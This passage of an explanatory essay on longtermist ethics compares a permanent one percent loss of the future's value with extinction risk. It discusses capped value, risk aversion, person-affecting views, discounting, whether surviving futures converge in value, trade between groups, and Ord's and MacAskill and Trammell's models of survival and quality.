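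Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result for average utilitarianism and for "variable value" views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows. With a large enough background population, both give the same verdicts as a view on which each new life adds its welfare minus the background average. Suppose everyone in a future population has welfare 2 and there is no background population. Removing one percent of those people leaves the average at 2, so an average utilitarian sees no loss. If there is also a background population a thousand times as large with welfare 0, removing the same people lowers the overall average by about 1 percent.

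The background may well be large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and that at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. These populations are much larger than the present one, but not much larger than that of a future spread across the galaxies. The background would probably have to include many alien civilisations to outnumber that future. The universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part people could ever reach, so there is room for them, but nobody knows whether they exist.

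#### Suffering and the missing floor

People who think value has a ceiling can avoid the question of aliens by applying the ceiling to the difference humanity makes rather than to the value of the universe. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) objects that this view will sometimes favor an option over another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some. People who hold it must also decide how to combine good and bad things.

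Suppose the cap applies to goods and bads separately. One star system of happy people gets halfway to the ceiling on goods, and one of miserable people gets halfway to an equally distant floor on bads. If people settle 10²² star systems and those in one percent of the systems become permanently miserable, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads almost −1, so the future is worth about as much as extinction. On a linear view that weighs goods and bads equally, the same misery would reduce the future's value by only 2 percent, because one percent of the systems would subtract from the total instead of adding to it.

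Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the cap would instead let the happy systems easily compensate for the miserable ones. But this creates what Forethought calls "scale tipping". If immense happiness and immense suffering exactly balanced, adding one utopian star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

It is hard to believe that there is a floor on how bad the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine all the resources of the solar system supporting beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. A hell ten times larger seems roughly ten times worse, even if a utopia ten times larger is not ten times better. But if the value of the future has a ceiling near common-sense utopia and no floor, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that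 worst future were greater than one in 10²².

This is a serious problem for people who want to use capped value to put survival first. Many of them adopt a ceiling so that tiny chances of enormous benefits will not control their decisions. But without a floor, tiny chances of enormous suffering still will. They could ignore very small probabilities, though they would then need the ceiling less.

The view that value is capped is most convincing when a loss leaves a rich and happy civilisation with slightly fewer resources, but it is much less reassuring when the loss consists of permanent suffering.

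Even for resources, someone who is unsure about the ceiling should not treat the loss as negligible. Suppose they give the linear view a 10 percent chance and the capped view at 10s a 90 percent chance. If the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on both views, losing one percent of resources reduces expected value by about 0.1 percent, some 200 times the reduction on the capped view alone. MacAskill and Assadi describe this way of comparing theories along with several others, and philosophers disagree about which is correct.

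### Risk aversion

A certain loss of one percent of the future has the same expected value as a one percent chance of losing all of it, but many people would fear the gamble more. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

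The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of choice that allows for this. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

If the full future is worth 1 and extinction 0, then with r(p) = p², a certain one percent loss scores 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of extinction scores 0.99², or 0.9801, which makes the chance of extinction almost twice as bad. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If r(p) is a power of p, a 1 percent chance of extinction is about 2.6 times as bad as a certain one percent loss at that limit. Risk aversion of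 this kind favours work on extinction, but by a much smaller factor than capped value does.

Risk aversion favours work to prevent extinction only if extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens the case for protecting the long-term future, because that work mostly reduces the risk of catastrophe. Pettigrew points out that people might instead survive in misery. In his model, a long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening. A long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ units and has a one in ten million chance. Extinction in the next century has a value close to zero by comparison and a 1 percent chance.

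Preventing extinction clearly raises expected value in this model, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But with r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's rises to 15 in 100 million. A moderately risk-averse person would then do better to support a peaceful end to humanity than to prevent extinction. Pettigrew does not say whether people should accept this result or give up one of the assumptions behind it. The probabilities are invented, but the model shows that a risk-averse person has strong reason to care about how well survivors live.

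Pettigrew argues that even people who like taking risks should choose cautiously for others. He imagines eight roped climbers who all want equally to reach a summit and to avoid injury. Five would accept the danger and three would not. Pettigrew thinks their leader, who has no time to consult them, should turn back. Buchak likewise holds that people should be very risk-averse when their decisions mainly affect future generations, whose attitudes to risk are unknown.

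Mogensen objects that respect for other people's attitudes to risk does not lead to this conclusion. Suppose two people, both with r(p) = p², can either each have welfare 5 for certain or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Each values the toss at only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so respect for their attitudes favours the certain option. But the toss is sure to produce a total of 11 instead of 10, so a utilitarian who judges actions only by their outcomes has to prefer it. Asking what each person would accept may also fail as a method when the choice determines who will exist. The objection weakens the case for requiring everyone to be cautious on behalf of future people, but it does not affect someone who is risk-averse on their own account.

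### Person-affecting views

Nearly all the people who would lose from a permanent one percent reduction have not been born, and whether many of them ever exist depends on what happens before then. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad mainly for people alive at the time, and a future with one percent fewer people may be no worse.

Some person-affecting views treat losses of quality differently. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish "narrow" views, on which outcomes containing different people cannot be compared, from "wide" ones, which typically match the people in one outcome with those in the other and compare their wellbeing. On a narrow view, it makes no difference whether distant generations flourish or suffer if different people would exist in each case. Greaves and MacAskill consider this implausible, and Parfit's conservation case shows why. On a wide view, it is important to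 improve the lives of a large future population that will exist anyway. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of artificial superintelligence, since a vast future population might exist whether its development goes well or badly.

A wide view can therefore make a small permanent loss far worse than a small risk of extinction. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future and all of them will be one percent worse off. The loss equals the wellbeing of 10¹⁴ people. A 1 percent chance that everyone alive today will die means 80 million expected deaths. People who reject the usual case for preventing extinction because it relies on the value of creating extra people may still have strong reason to prevent partial losses.

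### Discounting future welfare

Economists often give less weight to later benefits, partly because later generations may be richer or may never exist. A rate of pure time preference discounts future welfare simply because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument would fail with even a modest rate of this kind.

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a constant flow of welfare that lasts forever is worth only 100 years of that flow, and everything after the first thousand years contributes about 0.005 percent of the total. A permanent 1 percent loss that starts now is equivalent to losing one year of present welfare. A 1 percent chance of extinction now has the same expected loss, so discounting makes extinction the greater concern only when the partial loss starts later. If the partial loss begins only when people settle other star systems 500 years from now,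 it counts for about 1/145 as much as one that starts now.

Few philosophers accept pure time preference. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would be worse than 400 million deaths two thousand years from now, which is hard to defend if everyone's welfare matters equally. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38 percent of academic experts on discounting agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that any stronger obligations people have to their contemporaries would justify enough discounting to defeat their argument.

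### Is our universe too small to care about?

In 2014 the cryptographer Wei Dai raised an odder doubt, which applies to the whole achievable future. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation. The best current guess is about 10¹²⁰ operations, which is enormous but tiny compared with what might have been possible.

Dai imagined a bargain between Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who cares only about herself, made before either knows how large their universe is. Tom promises Eve his entire $1 million if it turns out to be small, and Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be unimaginably large. Both gain by their own standards, because Tom cares much more about what happens in a large universe than in a small one.

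A person who is unsure about morality might contain something like Tom and Eve. Bostrom and Ord have suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Dai realised that the delegates who care about astronomical numbers of lives would have traded away their influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. If our universe is one of the small ones, the delegates who now control the parliament care little about the universe's unused resources.

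But nobody made this bargain, and it is unclear why people should honour one they merely could have made. Dai still cared about the resources of our universe and became more sceptical of the moral parliament. Doing without such trades also has a drawback, since people may then choose an option that none of their moral theories ranks above some alternative. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai's 2018 follow-up, concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. If the argument succeeds, it gives people less reason to prevent either extinction or a partial loss for the sake of astronomical numbers of lives, and no reason to think that one matters more than the other.

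## Whether surviving futures differ much in value

A permanent one percent loss is possible only if surviving civilisations can differ in value by at least one percent. Bostrom suspected that most would differ by less, and this was his main reply to Beckstead. If every surviving future were worth between 0.999 and 1, the worst possible mistake about values or institutions would do no more harm than a 0.1 percentage point rise in the risk of catastrophe.

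### Two clusters of futures

MacAskill and Assadi made Bostrom's idea precise in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, where they call it Dichotomy. It holds if nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with value near zero and one with some high value, and if no action can move a future outside them. The condition about actions is demanding, since futures might fall into two clusters only because nobody has tried to produce anything else, and a bad constitution could still create a future in between.

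Dichotomy looks implausible at first, because a permanent ruler could make the world as good as possible, as bad as possible or anything in between. Its defenders therefore need a reason to expect no outcomes in between. A ceiling on value would be one, but as the previous section explained, it does little to limit the harm permanent suffering can do. The other reasons are that civilisations might drift towards the best outcome, or that the best use of resources might be so good that every other use is almost worthless by comparison.

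### Do good enough civilisations drift towards the best outcome?

Moral progress might work like a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would eventually achieve something like 90 percent. In a more extreme version, cultural competition pushes every surviving civilisation into the same form, which need not be a good one. Dichotomy would still hold, because even if survivors wasted most of the achievable value, nobody could change that.

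The obvious counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world and faces no competitors. Such a person might learn what is valuable and not care. Even if moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, the dictator could avoid moral arguments to keep their present aims. People in freer societies might also misunderstand what is valuable, put their own interests first or be constrained by earlier decisions.

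Many people are more optimistic than this. When MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse circulated drafts of "Convergence and Compromise", an essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), a surprising number of readers thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is best and pursuing it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that today's moral agreement will last. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but largely because they help with almost any other goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a hospital, but if technology could redesign minds, they would want to create very different beings. People also adopt the views of those around them for practical reasons. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove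 of it.

More reflection could even make people disagree more. Two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after walking ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced AI could reduce disagreement by correcting the factual mistakes and errors of logic that cause much of it today. But people might choose AI advisers as politicians choose human ones, to help them pursue the views they already hold.

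Their main argument does not depend on whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, most people may find them strange and may not want to act on them. If they don't, people who begin with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of an enormous range of possible experiences is best.

One reply is that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than pursue a fixed cause, should come to agree as they pool their information. Agreement theorems show that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions. So if future decision-makers are all unsure which moral theory is correct, their views about what is best should converge, and so should the futures they create, even if they are all mistaken.

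This works only for people with that motive. If one person simply wants to help chickens and another simply wants to help cows, no amount of information will settle their dispute. The theorems also assume that people start with the same beliefs, but people disagree in large part because their moral intuitions differ. So the reply gives some reason to think convergence is more likely among a thoughtful minority, but little reason to expect it from everyone who holds power.

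### What very rich people would buy

Another argument for convergence relies on wealth. People soon run out of ways to make themselves much happier with money, but there is always more good to do. MacAskill and Assadi write such preferences as

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. The benefit of extra x shrinks as x grows, while the benefit of extra y stays roughly constant.

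Suppose a person values spending x on themselves at f(x) = ln x and spending y on moral aims at g(y) = 0.001y, with x and y measured in comfortable annual incomes. Each extra unit spent on themselves is worth about 1/x, which is more than the 0.001 from moral spending until x reaches 1,000. A person with 1,000 incomes therefore spends nothing on moral aims, while a person with a million spends 99.9 percent on them. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even a weak desire to do good could determine how they use most of the galaxies.

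The argument shows that most resources will go to whatever people never tire of. But they may never tire of selfish things, such as living longer, collecting galaxies, or seeking status. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they succeed, but if many people want this, they can spend any amount of wealth competing for it. Others might build endless temples to a god who does not exist.

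Today's billionaires provide weak evidence. They own about $16 trillion, which at a real return of 5 percent would earn $800 billion a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. However, billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend. Some of what they reinvest may also go to charity later.

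Patient altruists might come to own a growing share of the world's wealth because they save more than other people. But patient people can also be selfish or fanatical, and the most important decisions may come long before the savers' wealth has outgrown everyone else's.

### Is the best use of resources a thousand times better?

Suppose there is a best thing to make with matter and energy, perhaps some kind of mind that feels extraordinary joy. MacAskill and Assadi call it "valorium". If it is thousands of times as valuable as anything else people are likely to make, nearly every other future is close to worthless compared with one devoted to it. They call this claim the extremity of the best.

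The test of this claim compares two averages of the value produced per unit of resources. The first average covers uses at least 90 percent as efficient as the best likely use. The second covers ordinary good uses, leaving out those that do harm and those at least 90 percent as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

How much surviving futures differ in value depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the uses future people are likely to choose. Even if nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, it doesn't follow that the best future is far better than the likely ones, because people can deliberately produce rare arrangements, as General Motors does when it makes cars.

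A heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, is not enough either. Suppose that, among good uses, the natural logarithm of value follows a bell curve and physics rules out anything above the 99.99th percentile. The best uses are then about 24 times as good as the ordinary ones if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, about 260 times as good if it is 2, and about 1,400 times as good if it is 3. All three distributions have heavy tails, but the claim is true only for the one with a standard deviation of 3.

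#### Evidence from human experience

Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that a person might give up ten years of life for moments he experienced during his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men exaggerated.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure how widely human pleasures and pains vary in intensity. They asked 97 adults to compare the most intense experiences they could recall with the second most intense. When people have a limited number of experiences, the top two should usually be further apart if the range of intensity is very wide than if it is narrow. Over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the next. More than 85 percent described a larger gap than their own 0-to-10 ratings implied.

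This supports a heavy tail only tentatively, since it comes from a small pilot survey that relied on memory. It also falls short of supporting the extremity of the best. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the strongest human pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, but the extremity of the best requires a factor of a thousand over the average of ordinary good uses.

Research on perception gives some evidence against a heavy tail. Under a Weber-Fechner law, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight roughly follow such laws, and pleasant feelings may too. But one kind of experience could be far better than another. Holding a baby is vastly better than eating ice cream, even though holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one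 baby. These laws also describe existing brains, and future people might build brains that respond differently.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would presumably choose the guaranteed ten years, which suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best they have had. Risk aversion could explain that choice, so another version replaces the gamble with three days of the best possible experience, about 1/1,200 of the ten years, followed by neutral life for the rest. The ten years as good as their best moments still seem at least as attractive.

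People may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Humans did not evolve to be happy, and our pain is probably stronger than our joy because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain as much in that time. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain.

All this evidence concerns pleasure and pain. Beauty or knowledge may also matter in itself, but nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times as good as enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people should remain agnostic, which seems right.

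The extremity of the best, even if true, would only weakly support putting survival first, because a peaceful, happy civilisation that never made valorium would have almost no value compared with one that did. Avoiding extinction would achieve very little unless people also changed what survivors wanted to make.

### When different groups own different parts of space

Even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than any other, some groups might adopt it while others do not. Suppose people who use resources perfectly own a share s of space, and everyone else gets a thousandth as much value from theirs. The future is then worth s + (1 − s)/1,000:

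| Share of space used perfectly | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.101 |
| 30% | 0.301 |
| 60% | 0.600 |
| 100% | 1.000 |

Surviving futures can then have intermediate values, contrary to Dichotomy. If a surviving future would otherwise achieve 30 percent of the possible value and the chance of survival is 80 percent, raising that share to 31 percent does as much good as reducing the risk of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points. Intermediate values are also possible with a wide basin if some groups fall outside it. Individuals can also produce them by dividing their wealth between good and wasteful uses.

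One objection is that division among enough groups could make futures more alike. Suppose each group independently has a 30 percent chance of using its territory well. With ten equal groups, the share of territory used well has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With ten thousand, the standard deviation is less than half a point, so nearly every surviving future would be worth about 0.3. It might then be best to concentrate on surviving until the division takes place.

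But this assumes that the groups' choices are independent and that nobody can change the 30 percent. A widely shared moral education, or the rules that decide who may claim territory, could affect all ten thousand groups at once. If one of these raised each group's chance to 31 percent, the average would rise by one percentage point however many groups there were, because having many groups only averages out differences due to luck.

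### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Nobody knows whether civilisations converge or how much better the best uses of resources are. MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to all surviving futures being worth nearly 1, and a 50 percent chance to their values being spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should then give a surviving future a 40 percent chance of being worth between 0.1 and 0.9. A person has to be confident of Dichotomy before planning as if it were true.

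This reasoning would be hasty if far more were at stake when Dichotomy is true. That might be so if civilisations converge only when there are objective moral truths, and much less matters without such truths. But objective moral truths would not guarantee convergence, because people could ignore them or make binding commitments before hearing the arguments.

The extremity of the best gives a better reason to think the stakes are higher. On some ways of comparing moral theories, the best futures are far more valuable if it is true, so even a small chance that it is true could dominate the calculation. But suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance to the best uses being ten times as good as typical ones, 9 percent to a thousand times, 0.9 percent to a hundred thousand times, and so on. These possibilities add 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value of the best uses. Each less likely possibility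 adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit. A method of comparison with this result is a poor basis for confidence in Dichotomy, and groups could still divide up space in any case.

### Why small moral errors could be expensive

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* that most surviving futures would fall far short of the best achievable one. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best, and they think few futures would be mostly-great unless people deliberately aimed at the best outcome.

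Societies have often lived with terrible wrongs that few of their members recognised, such as slavery, and many people now say the same of factory farming. The common-sense utopia described earlier might have similar flaws. Its citizens could own digital minds that deserve rights, or give so many rights to fast-multiplying digital minds that human values disappear. The utopia might also be too small. People could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. On many of these questions, every choice would be a disaster according to some reasonable moral view.

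A simple model shows how one error could remove most of the future's value. Suppose that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 and 0.03 has an average score of 0.78 but is worth only 0.02. If there are five independent factors and every score is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one in 1,300 is mostly-great.

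The independence assumption makes the model too pessimistic, because a society wise enough to get one question right will probably do better on others. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 0.17, and 13 percent of futures would be mostly-great. The result also depends on multiplying the scores, since a typical future would be worth 0.5 if value were their average instead. So the model shows that great futures could be rare even if people usually do fairly well on each question, but not that they are rare.

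People might also reject the conclusion because of what it implies about risk. If a wonderful-seeming future achieves less than half of the possible value, then a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of that wonderful-seeming future. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, for this reason, their view is not intuitively obvious. They suggest that people may overrate the utopias they can picture, much as they imagine that one more success will make their lives nearly perfect.

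#### Would most harmful lock-ins already count as catastrophes?

The multiplying factors also help to test Cotton-Barratt's weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most harmful lock-ins would leave less than 10 percent of the value people could otherwise have had. Suppose people would otherwise have got everything right, and a lock-in permanently sets some of the factors to random scores:

| Factors set at random | Chance that less than 10% of the value remains |
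|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 92% |

This makes the weaker form plausible for a takeover that settles every important question at once, but much less plausible for a single bad rule about, say, diversity. It also fails for many divisions of space. If value is proportional to resources, a treaty that gives a tenth of the galaxies to people who waste them reduces the total value by about a tenth, which is well short of an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt's "most" is a judgement about how many lock-ins are of each kind, which is an empirical question.

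### How much trade between groups could recover

A great future might not require everyone to agree. A rich enthusiast can buy most of the world's Julius Caesar coins with very little of its wealth, because other people care less about the coins. Groups with different moral views could trade in the same way. Suppose 99 percent of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and 1 percent want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes everything else, both get nearly all they want.

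Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade of this kind is the most likely route to a mostly-great future. Groups might also use the same resources for several purposes. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who have both.

Trade helps much less when groups want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes. Suppose four groups each own a quarter of space, each wants as much as possible of one specific thing, and none values what the others make. Each will then consider the future a quarter as good as it could be, and no trade can make it better for all of them. Groups that look similar may have the least to gain from trade. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist who wants to protect nature.

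So the outcome depends partly on how much the people with the best values own before trading begins. They may be a small minority even among those who always want more resources, because that group can also include selfish and fanatical people.

Threats could also undo the gains. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over territory. If people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out such threats, the loss is small if good and bad things carry equal weight, but the future becomes worse than extinction if bad things matter a hundred times as much. Even when nobody carries out a threat, those with better values may lose resources to people more willing to make threats.

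Trade also requires that the better views survive until people can bargain. A small ruling group might not include anyone who holds them, and a majority could ban what a minority values most, as most countries ban psychedelic drugs. Losing diversity can therefore permanently reduce the future's value, even if nearly everyone is content with the result.

MacAskill once thought that, if we survive, the future would on average achieve less than 1 percent of the value it could. Some of these arguments about compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and after further analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent. These are personal judgements about questions on which there is almost no direct evidence. MacAskill takes trade seriously and still expects survivors to miss most of the achievable value.

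### Large losses instead of small ones

If that estimate is roughly right, "a small permanent loss" understates what people could lose even if they survive. In MacAskill's earlier illustration, the chance of survival is 80 percent and K is 0.1. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the achievable value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

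At the lower end of MacAskill's range, survivors can expect only 5 percent of the achievable value. Permanently losing one percent of the achievable value would then be as bad as raising the risk of catastrophe by 16 percentage points, instead of eight.

Anyone who counts such a shortfall as an existential catastrophe could still follow Maxipok, but that would mean working on how groups divide space and how societies correct moral mistakes, as well as on pandemics and war.

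The shortfall could be large even if no one can reduce it. If cultural competition pushes every surviving civilisation into the same mediocre form, survivors will miss most of the achievable value, and people today can affect only whether civilisation survives.

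## Mathematical models that compare survival with quality

Even if survivors can expect to miss most of the achievable value, people may still do more good by working on survival than by trying to improve the future's quality. The answer depends on how much value each kind of change adds and how much effort it takes. In one simple model, Ord compares lasting changes by how they alter the value humanity produces each year. In another, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell leave out timing and multiply the chance of survival by the quality of what follows.

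### Ord's model of humanity's trajectory

Ord writes v(t) for the value humanity produces per year at time t. The present is t = 0 and humanity's end is t = τ. If the average value per year is v̄, the total value of the future, which is the area under the curve, is

V = v̄ × τ.

This only makes sense if people can assign value to particular times and add it up. Total utilitarianism allows this, and so does a view on which each extra person alive at the same time adds less value. A view that caps the value of the whole future does not, because the value of another good century would depend on how many there had already been. Ord gives equal weight to value at all times and keeps the total finite by assuming that humanity eventually ends. He leaves out any part of morality that is not about value, such as unbreakable rules.

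One way to change the future is to advance progress, so that humanity reaches every stage of its development sooner by a short time δt. To find what this is worth, call the value of the first δt of the original future A, and the value of the rest B. The original total is A + B. If humanity's end date stays fixed, people skip A, still get B, and have time for an extra piece C at the end. The new total is B + C, so the change is worth C − A. Value changes little over such a short time, so A is about v(0) × δt and C is about v(τ) × δt. The advancement is therefore worth about

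(v(τ) − v(0)) × δt.

If the end also comes sooner by δt, nobody gets C, and the change is worth −A, or about

−v(0) × δt.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares advancing progress in a way that also brings humanity's end forward to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. Advancing progress would not change the end date if humanity lasts until the Sun burns out or an asteroid hits. It would bring the date forward if people destroy themselves with a technology they would have invented anyway, or run out of resources. Ord does not say which is more likely. He notes that advancing progress could be good even if the end comes sooner, provided it lets people skip some of the danger they would have faced in the meantime.

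A speed-up is a lasting increase in the pace of progress, such as making 101 years' worth of progress in every 100 years. If progress runs γ times as fast, humanity completes its original τ-year history in τ/γ years. If the end date is fixed, this leaves (1 − 1/γ) × τ extra years at about the final level of value. Ord calls a fixed addition to the value of every year a gain, and a proportional increase in the value of every year an enhancement. He models a reduction in near-term existential risk as multiplying the chance of survival, so an increase from 80 to 81 percent multiplies it by 1.0125.

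Suppose a year of humanity's existence is now worth 1, an average future year will be worth 80 and the last year will be worth 100. In the table, γ is 1.01 wherever it appears, and the gain equals one percent of what humanity produces in a year today:

| Change | Formula | Value if the future lasts a million years | Value if it lasts a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, fixed end | (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt | 99 | 99 |
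| One-year advancement, moving end | −v(0) × δt | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, fixed end | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | 198,000 | 198 million |
| 1% speed-up, moving end | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −792,000 | −792 million |
| Gain of 0.01 a year | δv × τ | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1% enhancement | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 800,000 | 800 million |
| Survival 1% more likely (80% to 80.8%) | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 800,000 | 800 million |

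The possibility of an early catastrophe reduces all these values by the same proportion, so Ord leaves it out.

Advancing progress by a year is worth the same however long humanity lasts, whereas a one percent enhancement is worth one percent of the entire future. Matching the enhancement would require advancing progress by about 8,000 years if humanity lasts a million years, and by about 8 million years if it lasts a billion. Bostrom used essentially the same reasoning to conclude that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

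In Ord's terms, a permanent one percent loss is a diminution, the reverse of an enhancement. It reduces expected value by exactly as much as a one percent relative drop in the probability of survival, for example from 80 to 79.2 percent. This agrees with the exchange rate derived earlier.

But a permanent loss can amount to less than one percent of the future. If people destroy a work of art that adds a fixed amount of value each year, they cause a loss of constant size, the reverse of a gain. A loss equal to one percent of what humanity produces today is only about one part in 8,000 of what it produces in an average future year in the table. A mistake removes one percent of the future only if it reduces later achievements in proportion to their size, as bad values or institutions might.

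The comparison with advancements depends somewhat on the shape of the curve. If value grew by 1 percent a year until the end, advancing progress by a year would make every later year about 1 percent better, as an enhancement would. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long. He suggests that the value of a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time, because the volume it can reach does. The last years would then be worth four times the average, so a one-year advancement with a fixed end would add about four millionths to the value of a million-year future instead of one millionth, which is still far less than 1 percent.

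All these calculations assume that the change would not have happened anyway. Farming arose independently in at least five places, so the people who first took it up probably only brought forward a speed-up that would have happened without them. The same may often be true of improvements to quality. If people would have repaired a one percent loss after a thousand years of average value, the loss amounts to 800 units instead of 800 million. Ord thinks this is part of why existential risk matters so much, since an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

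### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell's model, in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, has no curve over time. They start with the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, multiply it by the chance of avoiding it in later centuries, and multiply again by the expected value of a future that avoids it throughout. They then assume that nobody today can change the risk in later centuries. That risk reduces the value of every option by the same proportion, so they drop it, and the value of the future becomes

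P × K,

where P is Surviving and K is Flourishing, measured as a share of the achievable value. They also assume that a future which ends in some later century is worth almost nothing compared with one that lasts, say, a billion years.

Unlike Ord, they don't have to add up value year by year. Someone who caps the value of the whole future can still use the model, as long as they can assign an expected value to the futures in which humanity survives.

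If P is 80 percent and K is 10 percent, the future's value is 0.08. Perfect survival would raise it to 0.10, and perfect quality would raise it to 0.80. The second gain is 36 times as large because K can increase tenfold, while P can increase by at most a quarter.

The ratio of 36 is easy to misread, because it depends on what counts as the same amount of improvement:

| Improvement | Gain from raising P | Gain from raising K | Ratio |
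|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its present level | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| One percentage point | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 1% of what is missing | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |

The top row is Ord's comparison of an enhancement with a reduction in risk. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the bottom row as a measure of scale, meaning how much value is at stake in a problem. But closing one percent of the gap in quality means raising K from 10 to 10.9 percent, whereas closing one percent of the gap in survival means raising P only from 80 to 80.2 percent. The model does not imply that the two changes take the same effort.

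The ratio is also very sensitive to P and K. At 65 percent survival and 50 percent quality, closing one percent of the gap in quality does only 1.9 times as much good as closing one percent of the gap in survival. At 95 and 5 percent it does 361 times as much, and at 99 and 1 percent it does 9,801 times as much. MacAskill and Trammell treat all of these inputs as reasonable and settle on a ratio of roughly 100. The model shows that quality could matter much more than survival, but the range is too wide to give a reliable figure.

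### What a unit of effort achieves

To set priorities, MacAskill and Trammell consider neglectedness and tractability as well as scale. In the usual version of this method, scale is the value of solving one percent of a problem, and tractability is the percentage of the problem that people solve by increasing their effort by one percent. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar or hour increases the total effort, which is higher when few people are working on the problem. The product of the three is the good that an extra dollar or hour does.

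They guess that quality is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, mainly because far more people want to prevent extinction. Even popular causes can contain neglected problems. For instance, many people work to prevent autocracy, but very few study how to prevent military coups that use AI.

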